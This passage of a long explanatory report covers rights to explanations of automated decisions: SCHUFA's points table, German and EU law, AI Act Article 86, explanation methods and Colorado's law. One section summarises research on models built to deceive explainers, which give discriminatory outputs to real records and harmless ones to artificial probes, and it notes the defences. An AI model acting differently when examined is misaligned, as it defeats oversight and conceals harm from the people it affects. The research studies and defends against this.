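| Instalment loan record | 19 for a repaid loan, 9 for no loan, 0 for an open or badly ended one | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 55 for having one, 0 for neither | Neither | 0 |
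| Identity check | 38 if a company has reported one, otherwise 0 | Reported | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | | **700** |

For credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms, the table has only the highest and lowest values, as Jäger lists them. Someone with an unpaid default gets no score, and SCHUFA instead tells companies that the default exists.

Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists SCHUFA's score bands. A score from 709 to 775 is "good", 642 to 708 is "acceptable", and anything lower is "sufficient". Lena's score of 700 is therefore "acceptable". In her old flat she would have had 63 more points, and her score of 763 would have been "good".

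Lena can also work out her own counterfactual explanations, without a post-hoc method or a lender picking out four reasons for her. With one fewer inquiry from a shop or phone company, she would have 728 points. If she applied for her first credit card now, she would lose the 24 points for having no card and 38 more for a second banking inquiry, dropping her to 638 points and a rating of "sufficient". This assumes that her last inquiry was more than 28 days ago, since SCHUFA counts inquiries within 28 days only once.

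But she still can't tell whether she will get a contract. Each company sets its own minimum score, and banks often look at income too, which SCHUFA doesn't score. A company may also still be using an older score. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were to use the new one at first and half by the end of 2026, with banks not following until 2028. People and companies see the same score, as SCHUFA advertises, only if the company has switched. Until her bank switches, Lena could correctly calculate a score of 700 and still be refused because of an older score she has never seen.

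### How a points table is built from data

SCHUFA's score is an interpretable model, since a person can recompute the result directly. Statisticians usually derive such a table from the records of past customers. They note who later defaulted, divide each criterion into bands, and measure how well each band separates those who paid from those who defaulted. The common measure is the weight of evidence:

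WoE = ln(share of all payers who are in the band / share of all defaulters who are in the band)

Suppose a bureau has records of 9,000 payers and 1,000 defaulters. In the past seven months, 900 payers (10 per cent) and 200 defaulters (20 per cent) had moved, so the weight of evidence for this band is ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69. Another 2,700 payers (30 per cent) and 150 defaulters (15 per cent) had lived at their address for over 20 years, so the weight for that band is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69.

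The bureau then fits a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum over the criteria:

ln(odds) = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ × WoEₖ

The weights βₖ keep the model from counting the same evidence twice. People who stay at one address for decades often also have old bank accounts, so each criterion gets a smaller weight when the model contains both.

Finally, the bureau converts the result into points. If it wants every 40 points to double the odds of repayment, it multiplies each βₖ × WoEₖ by 40/ln 2, or about 57.7. The two address bands are then 80 points apart with a weight of 1, or 48 with a weight of 0.6. The bureau then shifts the scale so that the lowest band gets zero, and rounds the points.

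SCHUFA's guide to the criteria lists the points but not the default rates behind them. An outsider can use it to check Lena's total, but not whether 94 is the right number of points for 20 years at one address. Adding up separate criteria also limits what the score can reflect. Lena loses 63 points for moving whether she left for a better job or because she couldn't pay the rent.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

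The best-known argument for using interpretable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who read it can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

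Rudin also points to errors in the data. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, relies on a questionnaire with more than a hundred items, and a typo in one of them can change a result without anyone noticing. A wrong entry is easy to spot in a short table. If Lena's table had shown a settled default, she would have noticed the mistake at once.

Rudin thinks simple models often predict as well as black boxes when the inputs are already meaningful, such as ages, amounts and counts of missed payments. Many different models then fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In data from Broward County, Florida, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Many engineers accept black boxes because they assume that simpler models predict less well. Rudin suggests that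 nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well, or at least that anyone who sells a black box should have to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task.

One drawback of publishing a formula is that people adapt to it. Few people will stay in a flat for 20 years to get 94 points, but many might put off switching banks to raise their score, which wouldn't make them any likelier to repay. That criterion would then predict repayment less well than it did in the data used to build the formula. A company also finds it harder to charge for a formula that anyone can copy, although SCHUFA still sells data its competitors lack.

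### What simplicity costs in accuracy

The standard scorecard seems to lose some accuracy. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 prediction methods on eight sets of consumer credit data. Several predicted defaults better than logistic regression, partly because complex methods can pick up combinations of factors.

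Modellers can recover much of this loss and keep the model readable. In *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues (2022) extracted simple yes-or-no rules from small decision trees and added them to a logistic regression. The combined model outperformed ordinary logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest, which combines hundreds of trees.

A broader comparison also supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets. An additive model uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. SCHUFA's score is also additive, but it has only twelve inputs and uses coarse steps instead of curves,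 so it could lose more accuracy than the models in the study.

SCHUFA's guide to the criteria gives no figure for how well the new score predicts defaults and does not compare it with the old scores. SCHUFA says it made the score easier to follow partly by using fewer criteria. This may have reduced accuracy, though other changes could have improved it. The previous scores dated from 2016, and inquiries made up 40 per cent of the weighting in the bank version. SCHUFA halved this to about 20 per cent because people now compare offers online far more often. The published points match this figure, with the two inquiry criteria worth 216 of the 999.

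### Complaints from people who could see the points

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) is an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations of complaints that people brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. Many had dropped from a top rating to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although nothing in their finances had changed. One man had more than €300,000 in liquid assets, no debts and a score of 695. Others had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores and received only general information about the method, or no reply.

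The advice centres wrote up these cases because they were especially striking, and vzbv warns that they can't show how common such problems are. People whose rating improved had little reason to visit an advice centre. The old and new scores also use different scales, so a lower rating doesn't prove that SCHUFA now considers someone a greater risk.

Even so, the complaints reveal a gap in what SCHUFA published. Readers can see from the table that the man with €300,000 has 695 points because none of the twelve criteria measures wealth. But neither he nor anyone else can use it to work out why a rating changed, because that also requires the old formula, which SCHUFA has not made public.

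Another man did use the criteria to find what he considered a mistake. He said SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of residence but would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration. He also asked where the entry had come from and got no answer.

Many of the other complaints were about the factors used in the score, not the arithmetic. One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" People also objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank, not having a credit card or being young.

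SCHUFA says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It explains the 55 points for a mortgage more fully, saying that banks check these borrowers thoroughly and usually lend only to people with stable finances (SCHUFA). On switching banks, vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

The statistical answer is relevant to a lender, who wants to know the risk but doesn't need to know its cause. It won't satisfy someone who moved for work and has never missed a payment. She wants SCHUFA to justify judging her by what other people who moved have done, and publishing the points doesn't do that.

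### What section 37a requires

A member state may authorise automated decisions by law if it protects the people concerned, and since the 2023 judgment a credit score can count as such a decision. German legislators have since settled part of this question by authorising such scores in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026. The April report of the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), contains the text of the section and the reasons for it.

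The section applies to scores that predict a person's behaviour in order to decide on a contract with her, and to credit bureaus' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. Nobody may calculate such a score from:

- sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin
- age, sex, name or data from the person's use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

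Companies may not score minors. They must show, using a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data they use are significant for predicting the behaviour in question. This requirement comes from the section's predecessor and would oblige SCHUFA to show that length of residence helps predict defaults.

On request, whoever calculates a score must tell the person in plain language:

1. which of her data and which criteria went into it
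2. how the most influential criteria, and categories of criteria, are weighted against each other
3. how much the score reveals about her
4. which scores the company has calculated and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year, so that it can't avoid answering a request by deleting the data. The person may also contest a decision based on the score, give their point of view and have a human decide.

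SCHUFA's table already covers the second item and goes further than the law requires. The third item is more demanding because it concerns accuracy. The Bundestag committee suggests giving the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates payers from defaulters. If a randomly chosen payer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter in 80 per cent of such pairs, the coefficient is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. A useless score would get 0 and a perfect one 1. The committee also wants companies to compare a person's score with the scores of other parts of the population.

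However, a Gini coefficient describes the whole scoring system, and few people will know whether 0.60 is good. Lena would learn more if she were told what share of people with around 700 points later defaulted.

Nothing on the list requires a company to tell people why it uses a criterion. The company must be able to prove that length of residence is statistically significant, but it doesn't have to show Lena the proof.

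In its cost estimate, the committee assumes that about 20,000 people a year will contest a score and that a company will spend 15 minutes on each challenge, including finding the data and writing the reply. That would be enough time to check an entry, but hardly enough to consider whether the score is inaccurate for that person.

The far-right party AfD raised a different objection in committee. Section 37a keeps the GDPR's exception for explicit consent, and the AfD predicted that applicants would agree to the use of further data in return for better terms. If courts allow this, the bans will give the people who most need credit less protection than other applicants.

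### Does length of residence count as address data?

Of the twelve criteria, time at the current address comes closest to breaking the bans. The old law let companies use address data as long as a score wasn't based on it alone. The Bundestag committee said this rule did too little to prevent discrimination and was easy to get around, so the law now forbids any use of address data in a score.

SCHUFA can count the years someone has lived at an address only because it stores the address and a date for it. On a literal reading, it therefore uses address data to calculate up to 94 points. SCHUFA could reply that the ban targets judging people by their neighbourhood, and that nobody can tell where Lena lives from "three months". The section doesn't define address data, and the committee's reasons don't mention length of residence. The words "without exception" support the strict reading, but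 the concern about discrimination fits SCHUFA's reading better. A data protection authority or a court will have to decide.

The ban on using age raises a similar problem, because Section 37a doesn't ban criteria that correlate with age. SCHUFA says that it doesn't score age, but a 22-year-old who opened her first bank contract and got her first credit card at 18 gets only 23 of the 69 points for the contract and fewer than 59 of the 81 for the card. She is missing at least 68 points that she can gain only by waiting, which is more than the 67-point width of the whole "good" band. Jäger reports that, according to SCHUFA, two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 still have a good or outstanding score.

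### The consumer credit directive

Section 37a is part of a German act that implements Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit. The directive requires lenders to check more carefully whether people can repay, and extends this check to "buy now, pay later" purchases. Lenders must base the check on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. In principle, member states may not set consumer protection rules that are stricter or weaker than the directive's in the area it covers.

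The directive also contains its own right to an explanation. If a lender's check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* points out that this right applies more widely than the GDPR's. The automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by showing that an employee made the final decision.

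Section 37a therefore requires SCHUFA to explain the 700 points, while the directive requires the bank to explain its own assessment, in which the 700 points may be one item beside Lena's salary and rent. The bank's duty could close much of the gap seen in CK's case, where the bureau had to explain a score but nobody explained the phone company's refusal. The directive wouldn't have helped CK herself, because it covers credit and not ordinary phone contracts.

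### Should the law demand justification instead?

Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that even a good technical explanation misses the point. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe her mood. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions the same way. He calls giving consumers weights and formulas a "regulatory fiction" because it satisfies the law on paper without helping anyone.

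The complaints about SCHUFA partly support him, because people who could see how many points they had lost for moving still wanted to know why moving should count. They could not have learned that from more detail about the formula.

They also count against his claim that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to consumers. The man who disputed his length of residence knew it mattered because SCHUFA had published the criterion. Lena can see from the table that she should postpone her credit card application. Górski's evidence comes largely from studies in which lawyers struggled with the output of post-hoc methods, such as passages of text that software had highlighted as important. Those studies are a good reason to doubt post-hoc methods, but adding up twelve numbers is much easier. He argues that even interpretable models usually take some skill to understand. That is true of a raw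 logistic regression but hardly of a points table.

A justification on its own would also be easier to fake. A bank could write Lena a persuasive letter about her modest savings when it had refused her because of her new address. The letter might cite real facts and the right provisions, and she could not discover that the score had decided the matter. Górski's comparison with judges obscures this risk, because a higher court can review whether a judge's reasons support the result, whereas a bank's reasons may never be reviewed. The risk grows if lenders have language models draft the justifications, as he suggests, although he would add a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate.

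Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both the technical account and the legal justification, and he objects mainly to lenders who give only the technical account. On that reading, Lena's bank would have to tell her that her recent move lowered her score by 63 points and also justify counting it. The bank could cite SCHUFA's statistics, and she could reply that she moved for a permanent job with a higher salary. Someone at the bank would then have to decide whether the general pattern applied to her.

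## The EU AI Act: explaining the system's role and testing explanation methods

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a human made with the help of AI. Under the GDPR, a company must explain a decision only if software made it alone or produced a score that almost entirely determined it, and the consumer credit directive covers only credit. The AI Act also covers jobs, education, public benefits, and life and health insurance.

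Marek, a hypothetical applicant, applies for an accounting job at a company that has bought a hiring tool to score every application from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads all 40 applications with the scores beside them and rejects Marek, who scored 41. Because she considered his file herself, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, he could still ask what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were.

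### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social affairs ministry, examines these conditions. It interprets them to mean that the tool's output must matter to the decision but need not settle it. The manual also suggests that Article 86 may cover people the GDPR leaves out altogether, such as someone harmed by a decision that a system based on another person's data or on data about nobody in particular. A company might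 also qualify, because Article 86 doesn't limit "affected person" to human beings.

In other ways the right is narrower than the GDPR's. It covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer their outputs from their inputs. According to the manual, these are hard to tell from simple algorithms. A fixed points table like SCHUFA's might fall outside the definition. The Act also exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people, as Marek's hiring tool does.

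Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Court of Justice has found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, so a person refused by a fully automated system may have to rely on that right instead. The manual describes the boundary between the two laws as unsettled and advises companies to answer under both when in doubt. Article 86 therefore probably adds little for a bank customer like Lena but much more for someone like Marek.

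### Who has the information

The Act calls the company that developed the hiring tool its provider and the employer its deployer. Article 13 requires the provider to make the tool transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and logs. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", which allows for a tool that has none.

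The employer owes Marek the explanation. According to the manual, its reply should include:

- the main criteria and how much each one counted
- the data about him that the tool used
- roughly how the system works
- how far the tool contributed to the decision, for which "low", "medium" or "high" would do
- whether the recruiter could depart from the score, and whether she did
- the main effects of the decision on him

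The employer can describe the recruiter's part, but perhaps only the provider can find out why the score was 41. The Act doesn't expressly require the provider to explain an individual score to the employer on request. A careful employer would put that duty in the purchase contract. Otherwise it may have to run a post-hoc method on a model it didn't build.

According to the manual, a credit bureau, by contrast, would probably count as the deployer of its own scoring system, because its score can be a preliminary decision. The bureau would then have to explain the score itself, as under the GDPR.

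Enforcement of Article 86 is weak. The Act sets no deadline for a reply, though the manual suggests using the GDPR's one-month limit. The Act's main list of fines also omits Article 86. By contrast, an organisation that fails to tell people it uses AI in decisions about them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

A 2026 amendment narrows this gap for some companies. The Commission's AI Office may now fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. These are mainly very large online platforms and companies whose AI systems run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. National authorities supervise most employers, and several member states had not yet appointed theirs in mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

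In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines that would make organisations offer explanations without being asked. It also proposes that anyone who gets no proper explanation should then be able to make a formal complaint. The Act doesn't require the Commission to write guidelines on Article 86.

### Which dates apply after the Digital Omnibus

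The AI half of the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), while the GDPR half is still under negotiation. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 86, but it postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) attributes the outcome to intense pressure from industry, Germany and sympathetic politicians.

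| Provision | Part of the Act | Date for systems in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for the organisation using the system | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11): telling people that AI helps decide about them | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86: explanation for the affected person | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |

The last date follows from the general rule in the amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, under which the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. Chapter IX isn't one of those exceptions, so Marek's employer formally has to give him an explanation already, 16 months before the provider has to supply the information needed for it.

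In practice he probably can't enforce the right yet. Under a transitional rule, Article 111(2), if a high-risk system came into use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every hiring tool now on sale came into use before December 2027. The ban on certain AI practices is unaffected, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules and doesn't list Article 86 separately.

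The transitional rule could also matter long after 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the rule covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If the provider of Marek's tool sold its first copy in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design, an employer could buy another copy in 2030 and still not have to give applicants an explanation under the Act. Providers will have a reason to argue that retraining a model on newer data doesn't change its design.

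### Turning the Act's wording into measurable properties

The Act's phrase "clear and meaningful" is too vague for an engineer to build to. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn the Act's wording into properties that an explanation method either has or lacks. They found more than 100 methods that work on any kind of model in 30 published surveys, and kept the ten that at least ten of those surveys cited.

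The lawyer among them then read the Act's provisions and decided which properties each one demands. For Article 86, these are:

- faithfulness: the explanation includes only factors that influenced the result and leaves out none that did
- robustness: similar cases get similar explanations, and, as a partial requirement, nobody can easily manipulate them
- low complexity: the explanation names few factors

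An explanation under Article 86 doesn't have to cover the model's full rationale, whereas Article 13 requires reasonable completeness. An explanation method must also be able to explain a single result after the fact, which ruled out one of the ten methods.

Sovrano and colleagues marked each method from 1 to 5 on each property and divided the marks by 5. Within each of the three groups they took a weighted average

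w = Σ λₛ × scoreₛ / Σ λₛ

where the weight λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property and 0.5 for a partial one. The total is the plain average of the three groups. SHAP got 5 and 5 for faithfulness, which gives 1.00. It got 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.80. Its 3 for naming few factors gives 0.60, so its total is 0.80. The same calculation on their published marks gives the full ranking for Article 86.

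| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few factors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each factor's share against a baseline | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules weighted with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Smallest set of factors whose presence or absence matters | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
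| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | A curve for each factor | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | Rules and weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | A tree that imitates the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | A simple model of nearby cases | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Averaging the marks is hard to reconcile with the law. Anchors comes second even though it got the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues class as mandatory. Marek could get different rules on Monday and Tuesday, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept this just because both rules were short. If a mark below 3 on a mandatory property disqualified a method, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would remain.

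The marks are also uncertain. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues checked them against the literature and changed every one. They didn't run experiments on a hiring or credit model or ask affected people whether they understood the explanations. The ranking stayed the same when they raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the marks. If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

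Sovrano and colleagues offer a high score as a guide to which methods are worth trying, not as proof of compliance. They suggest that an organisation could keep a SHAP analysis in its technical file and show people a simpler summary. Their list of properties may stay useful longer than the scores, because a lawyer and an engineer can debate each property.

An earlier mapping by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, was less encouraging. It derived requirements from data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duty of company directors to check advice for plausibility. Each area of law required different properties, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly in faithfulness and in telling the user how certain an explanation is.

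### Methods that disagree about the same result

Suppose a lender's score depends only on the share of the card limit an applicant uses. The table shows two possible models for an applicant who uses 80 per cent, with a baseline of 50 per cent.

| Share of card limit in use | Score in the steady model | Score in the uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (baseline) | 500 | 500 |
| 70% | 460 | 420 |
| 80% (the applicant) | 440 | 440 |

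In the uneven model, SHAP shows that the applicant's card use lowered her score by 60 points relative to the baseline. LIME, if limited to cases close to hers, shows the score rising by 2 points for every extra percentage point of use, so high card use appears to help her. Both results are accurate, but a letter based on SHAP would say that her card use counted against her, while one based on LIME would say that it counted in her favour.

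Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) documented such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and found that they often differed on the top factors, their order or their sign. In a further survey, data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

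As with counterfactuals, an organisation could send whichever result makes it look best. Article 86 doesn't specify a method, so each of those letters might pass as "clear and meaningful".

Defenders reply that the methods address different questions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods all fit a simple model to the complex one, but over different sets of cases and with different measures of error. They also proved that no method can be best for every set of cases. These results explain why the methods disagree and suggest choosing the question before the method. For instance, a regulator could require a comparison with successful applicants, which would remove most of the choice. The 2026 studies of American credit notices by Shanklin and colleagues and by Sudjianto and Burakov move in this direction, concentrating on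 the comparison group and on what each measure of faithfulness rewards.

### Models that deceive the explainer

LIME and the general version of SHAP query a model with altered copies of a person's data, many of which look like no real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a classifier with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if the record x looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial.

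Here f is a discriminatory rule and ψ a harmless one. A third program, trained to recognise artificial records, decides which of them answers.

The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their rule f used only race in the first two data sets and only gender in the third, so real people always got the discriminatory result. LIME, which mostly received outputs from ψ, usually ranked a harmless factor as the most important. The trick worked less consistently against SHAP.

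Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), some of the same researchers trained models that seemed to require equally large changes from two groups for the desired result. But after a slight alteration to their data, members of the favoured group could get that result with a much smaller change.

These attacks require deliberate fraud, and defences exist. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer developed a way to detect that a model treats artificial records differently, and to correct the explanation. An inspector can also test the model on real records, where f's behaviour is visible. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems. But Marek sees only one letter and has no records to test, so he depends on an authority to check the system for him.

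### What attributions cannot show

The two card models also show a limit of SHAP that holds even if everyone is honest. SHAP attributes a loss of 60 points to card use in both models. But if the applicant pays her balance down to 70 per cent, she gains 20 points under the steady model and loses 20 under the uneven one. She cannot learn from the attribution which will happen.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover SHAP and every other method whose shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline and whose shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of the shares for each model. If the model could be any of a sufficiently varied set, such an attribution may be no better than random guessing at showing whether a small change in a factor would raise or lower the score. In the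 worst case, a reader who recognises 90 per cent of the models in which paying down the card helps will also think it helps in 90 per cent of those in which it doesn't.

Another result casts doubt on the top marks that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for faithfulness. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024) that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to a factor that is irrelevant to the result, or no importance to a relevant one.

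A hypothetical lender refuses every applicant who has a past bankruptcy or no savings. If all four combinations of bankruptcy and savings are equally common, it refuses 75 per cent of applicants. A woman with both a bankruptcy and savings has a 100 per cent chance of refusal, and would have the same chance without the savings. Shapley values divide the 25 percentage points between her result and the average into +37.5 for the bankruptcy and −12.5 for the savings. If the lender based its letter on these values, it would tell her that her savings counted in her favour, although they made no difference to her result.

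The −12.5 is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, since savings do lower the risk of refusal for people without a bankruptcy. But Article 86 is about the decision on her application, and she would reasonably take the letter to mean that more savings might help.

The lender can avoid the problem shown by the theorems in two ways. It can constrain the model so that the score can never rise with card use, as Nair and colleagues recommend, which rules out the uneven model. It can also query the model directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues say is often better once someone has asked a definite question. For example, the lender can enter 70 per cent to see what score the model gives.

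### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

Marek wants to know whether the employer was wrong to reject him. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that standard explanation methods can't establish this. Advice on how to succeed next time assumes that the decision was valid, which is what someone challenging it questions. The paper finds that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors reveal errors only in cases similar to the person's own, which isn't enough to overturn the decision that person received.

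Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the tool would have recommended Marek if he had two years less experience. That looks absurd for an accounting job, so the tool has presumably made a mistake somewhere. But the explanation doesn't show whether the tool was wrong not to recommend Marek or would be wrong to recommend him with less experience.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* identifies three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards:

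- Incorrect data. The tool's record has Marek leaving accounting in 2021, when he only changed employers.
- Predictive multiplicity, meaning that other models disagree about the case. Five models might predict job performance equally well, with three of them recommending Marek.
- Overruling evidence that the system neglected. Marek has just passed a professional examination that the tool doesn't take into account.

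The paper argues that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. Marek should be able to find the wrong entry in his record by using the GDPR's right of access, and he can supply the examination result once he knows that the tool did not use it. Evidence from other models is much harder for him to get, because he has neither the training data nor the means to build them. A provider could run the comparison with little effort during development, but it has little reason to tell customers that its tool's result for many applicants depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

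Some researchers would change the form of the explanation instead. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) compares the best-known methods and hypothesizes that the better ones set out claims, the reasons for them and possible exceptions, as in a legal dispute. Marek could then attack a particular step, for example by showing that he falls under an exception. This approach suits systems that reason from rules, but a hiring model that adds up thousands of weights contains no arguments, so another program would have to construct them afterwards. Those arguments could be easy to contest and still have little to do with why he scored 41.

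The employer can answer part of Marek's request without any of these methods. To explain the tool's role, the employer needs records of who saw the score, when, and how often recruiters went against it. An authority can check these records. If recruiters had gone against the score in only 3 of their last 400 decisions, Marek would have good evidence that the human review was a formality, and he could claim his rights under the GDPR as well.

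## Colorado, California and Australia: what new laws require in a notice

Three laws outside Europe extend disclosure duties to many kinds of decision. Australia's applies from 10 December 2026, and Colorado's and California's apply from 1 January 2027. The laws differ in whether the organisation must write to the person affected and whether they learn why it decided against them.

In a hypothetical case, Rosa applies to manage shifts at a warehouse. Software scores her CV 38 out of 100 and rejects everyone below 60 before a recruiter sees the file. The employer wants twelve months of supervising experience, but the software recorded only four because it missed a year in which Rosa's job title was "team lead".

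### Colorado's duty to state the principal reasons

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States. The phrase "principal reason or reasons" came from credit law, but the Colorado law applied it to jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and other fields. If a high-risk AI system was a substantial factor in a decision against someone, the organisation had to tell that person the principal reasons, how the system had contributed, and the type and sources of the data.

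The duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings about how it would affect the technology industry, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Most critics objected to the act as a whole. Business groups called it vague and expensive for small companies, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act violated freedom of speech. The trade group Chamber of Progress came closest to objecting to the duty to give reasons when it argued that nobody can always pinpoint what makes an AI system's results discriminatory. A company that can't do that might also struggle to say why its system rejected Rosa.

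Colorado legislators proposed several changes to the law. One bill would have limited certain duties to systems that made a decision or were its "principal basis". Another, in August 2025, would have let people request up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision, while the CFPB considers no more than four useful in a credit notice. Legislators couldn't agree on the August bill and passed only the postponement.

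In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced the whole act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes the new act as decidedly narrower and says it omits detailed consumer disclosures, among other things.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The principal reasons for the decision | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it |
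| Data | Type and sources, in the statement of reasons | Types, categories and sources, on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The new act also requires a notice before an organisation uses such a system, but a prominent public posting is enough. The fuller disclosure must follow within 30 days of an adverse decision. Rosa's employer could write:

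> We have rejected your application for shift manager. An automated system scored it, and we reject applicants whose score is too low. You can use this link to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You may ask for your data, correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

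If Rosa followed the link, she might read "employment history, from your CV". She could then ask for her data and perhaps notice the four months, but she would not learn from the letter that they mattered. The act requires the human reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the score, so the reviewer would know what Rosa needed to dispute even if she did not.

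She also can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The draft rules bring reasons back

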